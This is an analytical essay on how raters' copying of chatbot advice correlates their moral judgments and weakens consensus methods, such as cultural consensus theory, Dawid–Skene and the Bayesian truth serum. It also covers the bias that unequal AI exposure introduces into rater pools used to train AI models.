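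Using models from different companies helped very little. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat milder result from ten open-weight models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

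Part of this correlation arises because some items are harder than others. Even when Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, which makes them independent once the item is fixed, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels. But in his simulations, difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the models' shortfall, the gap between 72% and 94%, depending on how finely he divided the items by difficulty.

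Kohli acknowledges that when the 100 people were nearly evenly split, the most common answer, which served as his answer key, may have been only the more popular reading. Two models that shared the minority's reading would then count as making the same error. This problem would be worse for moral questions. His tasks weren't moral, and future models may be less correlated. Still, raters consult these kinds of systems. If the 40 copiers used nine chatbots whose moral errors were this strongly correlated, they would be much closer to having two advisers than nine.

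The effective number is also limited because it measures how precise an average is, not how close it is to the truth. Among the 101 raters, 780 of the 5,050 pairs consist of two raters who copy the same adviser, so their errors are perfectly correlated. The average correlation across all pairs is therefore about 0.15, which gives an effective number of about 6. This number is the same whether the adviser is right 70% or 99% of the time.

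An average can also hide where a new source of information helps. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, a post on the blog elmerdata, summarises a paper by Yang Shu (August 2026) that added an outside check, such as running a program's tests, to a panel of AI judges. The effective number barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases where the panel was split. In the promise case, a developer whose raters are split 600 to 400 has no test to run.

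### Experiments with known answers

In the copying example, we assumed how raters responded to the adviser. Experiments can show what people do when they see one another's answers and want to answer correctly.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth. On two questions they saw no one else's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's individual estimates.

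The correct number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 838, because a few students guessed far too high. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, 174, which is less affected by very large guesses.

Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread within groups of students but did not significantly reduce the groups' errors. It also left the correct answer nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so a decision-maker who looked at the middle of the range was less likely to find it there than if the students had answered independently. The students became more confident as their estimates converged. Someone who consulted one of these groups could have mistaken its agreement and confidence for signs of accuracy.

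The groups' errors did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues suggest this was accidental. Most students guessed too low, but a few very high guesses raised the average, so it happened to pull them towards the correct answer.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, challenged the idea that influence generally makes groups less accurate. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralized network, a centralized network in which one person had far more influence than the rest, or a control group without social influence, and compared their estimates before and after they saw other people's. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* Group estimates became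 more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones. Becker and colleagues conclude that, under general conditions, the most accurate group judgments come from influence rather than independence.

A group can become more accurate by exchanging estimates, even without new information from outside, if the people who know more revise their estimates less. Suppose a meal contains 500 calories, and three people guess 480, 700 and 800, for an average of 660. If all three see the average and move halfway towards it, their new average is still 660. If the first person is confident and moves only a tenth of the way, while the others move halfway, the estimates become 498, 680 and 730, and the average falls to 636. In a centralized network, however, the person with the most influence may not be the one who knows most.

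The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because no single student dominated the groups in Zurich. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how centralized the network is and how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. In that model, whether influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd is at the start, so the question has no good general answer.

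A thousand raters who consult one chatbot resemble a centralized network with the chatbot in the middle. The experiments therefore give some reason, though not a strong one, to expect a loss of accuracy. The central person in the network was another participant with no special expertise, whereas a chatbot may know more than most raters. A chatbot also explains its answers, while the students in Zurich saw only numbers.

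In these experiments, the researchers could distinguish improvement from mere agreement because they had correct figures for the murders and calories. Lorenz and colleagues avoided questions about attitudes, such as views on abortion, because the answers can't show whether influence made a group wiser. They presume that people follow one another even more on such questions, but they didn't test this.

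### The argument without an answer key

**If there is a hidden moral fact, the argument still holds, but nobody can check it.** The mathematics requires only that one answer is correct, even if nobody ever finds out which. If raters are right 60% of the time and the chatbot 70%, having 40 of 101 raters copy the chatbot reduces the majority's reliability from 98% to 70%, just as it would for a question about calories. But a developer cannot measure any of these percentages.

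In the weighted-average example, the chatbot's advice moved the pool from 55 to 44.5 on the scale. For the same ratings, this shift reduced the pool's error from 15 points to 4.5 if the correct position is 40, but increased it from 5 points to 15.5 if the correct position is 60.

It is uncertain even whether independence makes a majority more or less accurate. If unaided raters are right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time. If 40 of them copy the adviser who is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people can't remain worse than chance, because anyone who discovered that she was could reverse her judgments. That argument suits weather forecasts, which can be checked, but a rater can't discover that she is usually wrong about promises if nobody ever finds out the answers.

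Testing raters on moral questions with obvious answers would help only a little. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun, and a rater who gets this right may still be unreliable about the uncle. The lack of an answer key also makes the effective number of raters hard to establish. Kohli could calculate how often models made the same errors only because he had a key. Without one, a high correlation between two raters' answers across many questions could mean that they share mistakes or that both are usually right.

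**If the correct answer is what ideal judges would conclude, the jury theorem argument still applies wherever those judges would agree.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how many people vote, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined. The verdict of Firth's ideal observer meets this requirement.

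A developer can partly check how closely raters resemble the observer, even though it can't consult the observer itself. It can test whether they understood the facts of the case, thought about how the uncle would be affected, and would give the same answer if the uncle were the one with the $2,000 offer. This comparison also makes it easier to judge when a loss of statistical independence is worth accepting. If a chatbot explains to all the raters why short notice makes the uncle's position worse, their ratings may become more correlated, but the raters also come closer to being fully informed. If it only tells them what to conclude, it correlates their ratings without making them better informed.

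Passing such checks would make raters' conclusions more credible without proving them correct. The theorem does not show which answer a majority should choose when ideal judges would disagree.

If there is no further standard, the argument about accuracy does not apply. Condorcet's p is the probability that a rater is right, so if nothing makes either answer right, both p and the chatbot's reliability are undefined. It would then be a mistake to say that the raters lost or gained accuracy by copying the chatbot.

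The wording of the task can still give raters a question with a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union differs from asking whether membership is "better for the UK". A developer could likewise ask raters which answer most people in their country would find acceptable. That question has a correct answer, which the developer could check with a survey, even if there is otherwise no correct answer to whether the user should keep her promise. The jury theorems would apply to the raters' guesses about public opinion, and a shared adviser that misjudged public opinion would make those guesses less accurate.

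If the developer instead asks raters what they themselves think, it can still use the effective number to estimate how precisely the pool's average reflects the average view of a larger population. Correlated ratings make the pool's average less precise, as in any opinion survey, but that average estimates what people think about the promise, not what the user ought to do.

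## Methods that infer an answer from agreement among raters

When a developer has no answer key, several methods try to reconstruct one from the ratings, or do something similar. They can work well on factual questions. All of them use agreement among people's responses as information, so they depend on why people agree.

### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks villagers which plants are medicinal may know neither the correct answers nor which villagers know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both at once. Their method takes a table of responses, with a row for each person and a column for each question, and gives each person a score, called cultural competence, and each question a most probable answer.

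The method assumes that every question has one correct answer for the whole group, that each person's competence is the same on every question, and that people answer independently once we hold the correct answers fixed.

Competence, D, is the probability that a person knows the answer. On a yes/no question, someone who doesn't know it guesses, and is right half the time. Two people therefore give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise:

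agreement rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

Rearranging gives the formula at the centre of the method:

D₁D₂ = 2 × agreement rate − 1

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three competences. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher finds the best-fitting competences using factor analysis, a technique that explains many correlations by a few underlying quantities. She then weights each person's answers by ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], where D is that person's competence, and chooses the answer with the greater total weight. The weight is 0 for someone who always guesses, 0.85 for a competence of 0.4 and 2.9 for a competence of 0.9, and it grows without limit as competence approaches 1.

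Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed only the claim that an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which most of the students wrongly believed. With only four of the students, two of whom knew little, it recovered 37 answers.

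The method includes a check on its assumptions. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, one factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. Every rater should then have a positive loading on the first factor, and that factor should be several times as large as the second. In the students' quiz, it was about five times as large.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Clinicians may record different answers from the same patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for estimating how often each clinician makes mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response. The model later became a standard tool for combining labels from crowdworkers.

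The input is again a table of responses. Each rater has a confusion matrix instead of a single competence score. For each possible correct answer, the matrix lists how often she gives each response. It can show, for example, that a rater recognises harmful outputs but often calls harmless ones harmful too.

The algorithm begins with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's confusion matrix by comparing her responses with those answers, then uses the matrices to recalculate each answer's probability, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop improving. It outputs a probability for each possible answer to each question, along with the confusion matrices.

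The model assumes that raters' responses are independent once we hold the correct answer fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes this as raters making independent errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has proved very useful.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum (2004) for questions on which nobody can check whether people are answering honestly. Each respondent gives her own answer and estimates the percentage of other respondents who will give each answer. According to MIT's page *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied the method to subjects including artistic judgments and medical diagnoses.

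Each answer receives the score

ln(share of respondents who gave it / average share that respondents predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. A positive score means that the answer was more common than people expected. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who thinks the user should keep her promise will usually expect that view to be more common than raters who disagree expect it to be. The rater therefore predicts that the group will underestimate how common the view is, so reporting it honestly has the best expected score. The argument holds only if the rater believes that others are also answering honestly and predicting as well as they can.

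The output is a score for each respondent, but Prelec, Seung and McCoy extended the idea in 2017 to choose an answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it. Suppose 70% of the students say that Burton starred in *Spartacus*, and the students predict on average that 80% will say so. "False" then gets 30% of the answers against a predicted 20%, so the method picks it. This can happen because students who know the truth may also know that most people get it wrong.

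The theory assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that their opinions are independent given the actual distribution. Opinions can therefore be correlated, as long as the correlation comes only from facts about the population that respondents take into account when they predict.

### How copiers come to look like experts

Suppose raters answer many yes/no questions about promises, each of which has a correct answer, and each rater is right 70% of the time. If two raters answer independently, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. The cultural consensus formula gives

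D₁D₂ = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16

and since the two are equally reliable, each has a competence of 0.4. This is correct, because someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose both raters copy the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. They agree on every question, so the formula gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The method therefore estimates each rater's competence as 1, a perfect score, though both are still right only 70% of the time. It also gives their answers far more weight than anyone else's, because the weight grows without limit as estimated competence approaches 1.

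The table shows results for a pool of 101 raters, some independent and some copiers. Each rater is right 70% of the time, as is the chatbot, and there are enough questions for the agreement rates to stabilize.

| Copiers | Competence of each copier | Competence of each other rater | Simple majority right | Cultural consensus answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
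| 10 | 0.68 | 0.38 | over 99.9% | about 98% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 98% | 70% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 70% | 70% |

When 20 raters copy the chatbot, a majority vote still works well, but the more sophisticated method does much worse. It gives each copier a weight of about 3.4 and each of the 81 independent raters about 0.57, so the copiers have a total weight of about 68 and the independent raters about 46. The method would therefore choose the chatbot's answer even if every independent rater thought it was wrong.

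The check for a single factor offers some protection. With 20 copiers, the first factor is only about 2.6 times as large as the second, which should make a careful researcher suspicious. With 40, it is about 5.4 times as large, a slightly higher ratio than in the students' quiz. If everyone copies, there is only one factor, so the pool passes the check.

The Dawid–Skene model goes wrong more gradually. If it starts from the majority's answers in the pool with 20 copiers, the copiers match those answers 72% of the time and the other raters about 70%, because the copiers vote as a block and sometimes swing the result. The next round gives the copiers slightly more weight, which makes the estimated answers match theirs slightly more often. The copiers' advantage grows each round until the estimated answers are the same as the chatbot's.

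Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested the Dawid–Skene model and other methods on real labels, including preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced up to 20% of the labellers with simulated ones who copied a language model, and added others who answered at random or mostly repeated the most common label. They then measured how well each method could tell the original labellers from the simulated ones. The Dawid–Skene model did well when few labellers copied a language model, but much worse as more did. On the preference data, with GPT-4 as the source of the copied labels, its average score was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the worst tenth of trials it scored 0.41 or lower, which means it rated the copiers above the original labellers.

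The truth serum can also reward copying. Suppose 60% of the 1,000 raters in the promise case would say yes on their own, but 400 of them copy a chatbot that says no. The other 600 answer for themselves, 360 yes and 240 no, so the totals are 360 yes and 640 no. If the raters don't realise how many are copying the chatbot, they might predict 60% yes and 40% no. "No" then scores ln(0.64/0.40), or 0.47, and "yes" scores ln(0.36/0.60), or −0.51. The chatbot's answer is surprisingly popular only because the raters underestimated the copying. If they had foreseen all of it and predicted 36% yes, both answers would score 0.

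### Consensus among language models

Agreement from a common source can easily pass for a shared culture. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated a panel for each of 20 countries by asking one language model to answer moral dilemmas about car crashes as four personas. The personas, based on survey data, were a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus one for the country as a whole. Every country's panel passed the test from cultural consensus theory, although the personas split on about one dilemma in ten.

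Dao-Sy and colleagues treat this as a sign that the panels are coherent. But they acknowledge, when describing their statistical model, that all the personas share one language model. Four personas prompted from one model would probably agree whether or not the country's people do. The comparison with real people's judgments is better evidence for the panels, because using them brought six of seven language models 10% to 24% closer to those judgments.

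Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, asked ten language models, with six prompts each, to answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries would, and compared the consensus among the models with the consensus among human respondents. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus answers matched the human ones on only 48% of questions in the less ethnically diverse countries and 36% in the more diverse ones. On religious values, the models also agreed more than people did, but their consensus answers matched the human ones on 80% to 100% of questions. How strongly the models agreed was therefore a poor guide to whether they had described the country correctly.

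When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed models and people together, some models had higher competence than the human respondents on some topics. They warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, because competence measures only how closely a respondent's answers follow the majority pattern. The same caution applies to human raters, whose labels came to resemble GPT-4's when the raters saw its suggestions.

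### What the inferred answer means for a moral question

In cultural consensus theory, the "correct" answer is the one the group shares, even when everyone answers independently. Romney and colleagues applied the method to 24 people in a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second only 8%, average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Polio is contagious, but 17 of the 24 people said it isn't, so the method almost certainly classified it as non-contagious. The method accurately described what the town believed, and its confidence levels applied only to those beliefs.

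If independent raters from one community answered questions about promises, the method could similarly find that the community expects people to keep a promise to an uncle when a better-paid offer comes along. A developer may have good reason to want this information, since a chatbot could use it to warn a user that her family will probably think badly of her for breaking such a promise. This use corresponds to Coyne's second group of tasks, where the standard is what a community believes. The developer would separately have to choose which community's views to collect, and whether to seek the views people held before they consulted AI.

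The inferred answer doesn't establish what the user ought to do. If there is a hidden moral fact, the community may be wrong about it, as the town was about polio, and its members may be far from ideal judges. Even if there is no standard beyond the community's shared view, the method doesn't show why the user should follow that view.

The method gives less weight to raters who disagree with the others. It would have estimated an abolitionist's competence as low in a slaveholding town, because she disagreed with her neighbours, and discounted her answers on every moral question in the set. This is reasonable for describing the town's moral views, but not for finding out whether slavery is wrong.

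The method can also show that raters have no shared view. In the same town, people sorted the diseases by whether each needed hot or cold remedies. The first two factors explained similar shares of the variance, 23% and 20%, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs on the subject. A developer who asked about abortion might get a similar result, which would be worth knowing. But if the raters had all copied their answers from one chatbot, the developer would find a strong consensus instead.

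### Models with several cultures or correlated raters

Defenders of these methods can reply that newer versions relax the assumptions. One family of models allows several "consensus truths", so that each subgroup has its own answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version for answers on a continuous scale. It estimates the consensus answers, the difficulty of the questions, and each respondent's competence and habits in using the scale, such as a tendency to mark everything high.

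In the pool with 40 copiers, a model of this kind could plausibly find two cultures, one with the chatbot's answers and one with everyone else's. This would be an improvement because the chatbot would no longer determine the answer for the whole pool. But the results would not show which group had copied, because the copiers would look like a small and unusually united culture, as members of a strict religious community might.

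These models also need more data than developers usually collect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models can't be applied to a single question, because they estimate competence from a person's answers to many questions on the same topic. To separate several cultures, a model needs enough members of each group answering enough of the same questions. A rater who judges a dozen unrelated prompts provides very little usable data.

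If every rater copies the chatbot, their responses are as unanimous as those of perfect experts, so no amount of response data can distinguish the two groups. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the correct answers to some of the questions, a record of who consulted the chatbot, or the chatbot's own answers.

Zhang and colleagues use the last of these. The developer asks a language model the same questions it asks the raters, and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a rater gains points when she and another rater give the same answer to the same question, and loses points when her answer to one question matches the other rater's answer to a different question. A rater who copied the same language model will give nearly the same answer throughout the group, so her gains and losses cancel out. Raters who noticed something about individual questions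 that the language model missed will agree more often on the same question than on different ones, and score above zero.

On the preference data, the average score for separating the original labellers from the simulated ones was 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the Dawid–Skene model. In most cases, the scoring method did better with the language model's answers than without them, even when the developer had answers to only half the questions. But the results depended on the developer using the same language model as the copiers. When they used different ones, the copied labels often still agreed with human labels in ways that the developer's model didn't account for.

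The method also targets raters who copy the chatbot's answer outright on some or all questions, not those who combine it with their own. Its theory assumes that a rater's honest judgment is related to the language model's answer only through the correct answer. This assumption would be false for a rater whose views on promises came from conversations with a chatbot months earlier, even if she now answers every question herself. If a rater read the chatbot's arguments and was persuaded by them on every question, she would score no better than someone who pasted in its answers.

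## Representativeness and rater pools exposed to AI

A developer may ask raters about the promise because it wants its chatbot to reflect the public's moral views, not because it thinks the raters are good judges of promises. The ratings then estimate the distribution of views in some population. If 56% of US adults think the chatbot should advise breaking the promise but only 52% of the rater pool thinks so, the pool is off by 4 percentage points, whether the 56% are right, wrong or neither. Representativeness therefore makes sense on all three readings of "no ground truth".

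The developer still has to choose a population, such as its chatbot's users or everyone the chatbot's advice might affect. The uncle belongs to the second group but perhaps not to the first. AI advice adds another choice, because a population's views can depend on whom its members have consulted and how long they have thought.

### Which views the pool should represent

Suppose 60% of a population would favour breaking the promise if nobody had ever asked an AI system about such things. Some people have asked, and as a result only 56% favour it today. If everyone heard the best arguments on both sides and had a weekend to think them over, the figure would be 45%. A developer could reasonably try to estimate any of these numbers, and the views it chooses to estimate are its target views.

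**Views without AI exposure.** The best argument for this target is that training on users' present views is partly circular, because the developer is partly measuring the influence of earlier chatbots, possibly including its own. This influence differs from that of parents, priests and newspapers, which nobody proposes to subtract, because it can come back to the developer as evidence that its product already reflects the public's values. A more serious difficulty with this target is that such views are hypothetical for anyone who has taken moral advice from a chatbot. As more people do so, fewer are left who can report these views directly, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

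**Current views** are the views people hold and act on, and an ordinary survey can measure them. If someone changed her mind about promises after talking to a chatbot, the new view is still hers. A developer that discounted it because of its source would be overruling her about her own opinion. The drawback is that current views include any effects chatbots have had on public opinion, along with views people would give up after ten minutes' thought.

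**Views after reflection.** Many people have never considered whether a better-paid offer justifies breaking a promise, and a rater who answers in thirty seconds may report a view she wouldn't stand by. A developer whose chatbot will advise millions of people might prefer to know what the public would conclude after thinking it through. This differs from asking what ideal judges would conclude, because the target is still a distribution of views and nobody has to claim that any of them is correct.

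The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for estimating views of this kind, called deliberative polling. Pollsters draw a random sample of the public, and an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue sets the agenda and prepares briefing materials that aim to be balanced (Fishkin, 2018). The participants read the materials, question competing experts and discuss what ought to be done. Luskin explains in *Deliberative Polling* that the method is motivated by the fact that most citizens know little about politics, rarely talk about it, and talk to people like themselves when they do. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

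The results can differ greatly from those of an ordinary poll. In eight projects on electricity supply in Texas, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from about 50% to 84% on average, according to McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*. The article attributes the change to information, since the public knew little about electric utilities beforehand. People have less to learn about a promise to an uncle, so the shift would probably be smaller. Still, a developer that hasn't decided whether to measure current or reflective views could be uncertain by tens of percentage points before it recruits any raters.

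Participants in a deliberative poll all read the same briefing, so their opinions share a cause. The organisers accept this because they want informed opinions, and they guard against a slanted briefing with a committee whose members disagree and experts from competing sides. Raters who ask the same chatbot for its verdict also share a source, but without these safeguards. Exposure to AI therefore doesn't show that a rater's view is reflective. It doesn't show that the view is unreflective either, because a chatbot that set out the strongest case for each side would have given her part of what a briefing provides.

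In deliberative polling, the views people report after reflection depend partly on who organises the reflection. A different committee or a longer weekend might produce a different figure. The method is also far too slow for a developer that needs ratings of thousands of answers, though the developer could use it for a few dozen common moral questions.

### The bias from unequal exposure

Suppose the developer wants current views. Without AI exposure, 60% of people would say yes to breaking the promise. Among people who have consulted AI, exposure changes this percentage by some amount, the average shift. The percentage of yeses in any group is then

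60 + share exposed × average shift

Assume for now that the rater pool and the population would have had the same views without AI, and that exposure has the same average effect in both. When we subtract the population's percentage from the pool's, the 60 cancels, leaving

bias = (share exposed in the pool − share exposed in the population) × average shift

Suppose 60% of people who haven't consulted AI say it is acceptable to break a particular promise, and consulting AI lowers that share by 10 percentage points. If 80% of the rater pool and 40% of the population have consulted AI, then 52% of the pool and 56% of the population will say it is acceptable. The bias is 4 points, or 40% of the 10-point shift, because the share who have consulted AI is 40 points higher in the pool than in the population.

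The formula depends on the difference in exposure, not its level. If everyone in the country had consulted AI, including all the raters, both percentages would be 50% and the pool would represent current views well, even though AI had influenced every rating. A developer that then recruited only people who had never consulted AI would get 60% and be 10 points off, because the lack of exposure that freed its raters from the common cause would also make them unrepresentative.

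If the developer instead wants views without AI exposure, the relevant population share is zero and the bias is 80% of 10, or 8 points, even if the pool and the population are equally exposed. If the developer wants views after reflection, the formula can't be used to calculate the bias, because reflection might move people in the same direction as AI advice or the opposite one. With the figures above, the exposed pool happens to be closer to the public's reflective view of 45% than the public's current view is, since the pool's 52% is 7 points above it and the public's 56% is 11 points above it.

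Chance also affects the result, because a different 1,000 raters would give a slightly different percentage. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a percentage it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) = 0.016

or about 1.6 points. We can use this simple formula because the ratings are independent once the advice is held fixed.

Recruiting more raters reduces the standard error but not the bias. Suppose 52% of the rater pool says yes but 56% of the population would, a bias of 4 points. With 1,000 raters, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%. With 10,000, it runs from about 51% to 53%. Neither interval contains 56%, and the larger pool only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. A random sample of about 150 people has a standard error of 4 points, so it would be roughly as accurate as an infinitely large pool with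 this bias.

An error of 4 points can affect a reward model more than its size suggests. If the population splits 56 to 44 but the raters split 52 to 48, the Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 0.24 to 0.08, so the model would learn a preference only a third as strong as the population's.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Raters who use AI for hours a day might be moved further than people who use it once a month. If the average shift were 12 points among exposed raters and 8 among exposed members of the public, the bias would be 0.8 × 12 − 0.4 × 8, or 6.4 points. Equal exposure would then not guarantee an unbiased result. People who sign up to do small online jobs may also differ morally from everyone else for reasons unrelated to AI, which would add a separate error in either direction.

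### Why weighting by age or party is not enough

Survey researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If people over 50 make up half the population but only a quarter of the sample, the researcher counts each of them twice and counts younger people less. A developer might hope to remove the exposure bias the same way, since younger people use AI more. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that in a February survey of US adults, 61% of people under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 or over.

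These figures also show the problem. Every age group contains both users and non-users, and age weights cannot correct a pool that has too many users within each group. Here is one way the 80% and 40% in the example could arise:

| | Share of population | Exposed, population | Share of pool | Exposed, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| 50 or over | 50% | 20% | 25% | 65% |
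| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 100% | 80% |

When the developer weights the pool so that each age group counts for half, exposure in the pool falls from 80% to 75%, and the bias falls from 4 points to 3.5. Most of the bias remains because a 60-year-old who rates chatbot answers online is much more likely to have consulted a chatbot than other 60-year-olds are. Adding sex, education or party to the weights would help only to the extent that these characteristics explain why raters use AI more than the public does. If raters use AI more because they spend their days at a computer doing small jobs for money, weighting by party will do very little.

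Standard polling practice doesn't correct for exposure to AI. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,082 US citizens from a panel that people choose to join. YouGov weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education, region, party, voter registration and past voting. The variables it listed didn't include AI use, the subject of the survey.

Weighting by exposure itself would work in principle. In the example, the developer would give each exposed rater a weight of 0.5 (40%/80%) and each unexposed rater a weight of 3 (60%/20%). Exposed raters say yes 50% of the time and unexposed raters 60%, so weighting gives the correct result, 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56%.

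To do this, a developer would need to know which of its raters had taken moral advice from AI, and what share of the population had done so, using the same definition for both. A yes-or-no definition is also crude, because someone who once asked a chatbot about a parking dispute has much less exposure than someone who asks it about her marriage every night. Even with perfect records, the developer would have to assume that its unexposed raters think like unexposed people in general. Only 200 raters in the pool are unexposed, and they now provide 60% of the result, so any unusual views among them would affect it a lot. The uneven weights also make the 1,000 raters only about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones, which raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

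The problem is harder for a developer that wants views without AI exposure. It could discard the 800 exposed raters and use the other 200, with a standard error of 3.5 points. But this gives the right answer only if the people who avoided AI hold the views that everyone else would have held without it. Someone who avoids chatbots because she thinks people should work out their duties for themselves might also be stricter than average about promises.

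### How a shared adviser can hide minority views

A pool can match the population's average and still misrepresent its members. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 raters come from a community in which a promise to an older relative is close to sacred. Without advice, they would rate their agreement with breaking the promise at 10 on the scale from 0 to 100, and the other 900 would rate theirs at 60, for an average of 55. Now all of them read advice that amounts to 55 on the scale and give it a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier model of advice. The 100 move up to 23.5 and the 900 move down to 58.5, which leaves the average at 55.

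The average shift is zero, so the exposure-bias formula gives a bias of zero however many raters consulted the chatbot. But the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 50 points to 35. If the developer reviews any advice that a tenth of raters strongly reject, meaning they mark it below 20, it would review this advice based on the marks from before the raters consulted the chatbot, but not based on the marks from afterwards.

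The developer can't undo this by giving the community's members more weight in the average, because they would still be at 23.5 instead of 10. A larger pool wouldn't help either, since 1,000 members of the community who read the same advice would report the same softened view as 100.

Whether the softened view is an error depends on whether the ratings are meant to measure what the community thinks now or what it would think without AI. If community members outside the pool have been reading the same advice, 23.5 may accurately report what the community now thinks, but it is a poor guide to what its members would think without AI. If only the raters have read the advice, the pool misrepresents the community on both measures.

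Written answers can lose variety too. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that summaries written with a language model's help were high in quality but similar to one another. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers how AI-written text affects crowdsourced studies, and 24 of the 127 who answered mentioned more uniform responses. These are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that if a developer asks raters to explain their judgments to find out what a minority objects to, the explanations may give the majority's reasons in a chatbot's words.

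Developers who collect ratings of contested questions hope to learn, in large part, how groups differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from diverse places and backgrounds, including samples that matched the UK and US censuses. The participants talked to language models, often about controversial or value-laden subjects, and rated the replies. The researchers gave them no guidelines about what counts as a good reply, because they wanted to record disagreement. They also linked each rating to a profile of the rater. Developers can use such data to check whether an answer that pleases most people offends a particular group. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it matters which people set the norms for a model, so a developer can't treat raters as interchangeable even when none of them has consulted AI.

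PRISM dates from a time when fewer people used chatbots. In Pew's surveys, 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2024 and 44% in 2026. If a repeat of the study now found smaller differences between groups, there would be at least two explanations. The groups might have converged in the population, or only the raters might have converged, because they use AI more than other members of their groups do. PRISM participants reported how familiar they were with language models, so researchers can compare more and less familiar people within a group. Familiarity is closer than age or sex to the measure needed for weighting by exposure, although knowing how a chatbot works isn't the same as having asked one for moral advice.

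### How often raters use AI during a task

Early estimates of language model use among crowd workers were high. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave a summarisation task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs. They used keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The follow-up on prevalence and prevention estimated around 30%, and about half that when researchers asked workers not to use one or made it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste. Language models are good at summarising, so these estimates are weak evidence of how often people would seek help with a moral rating.

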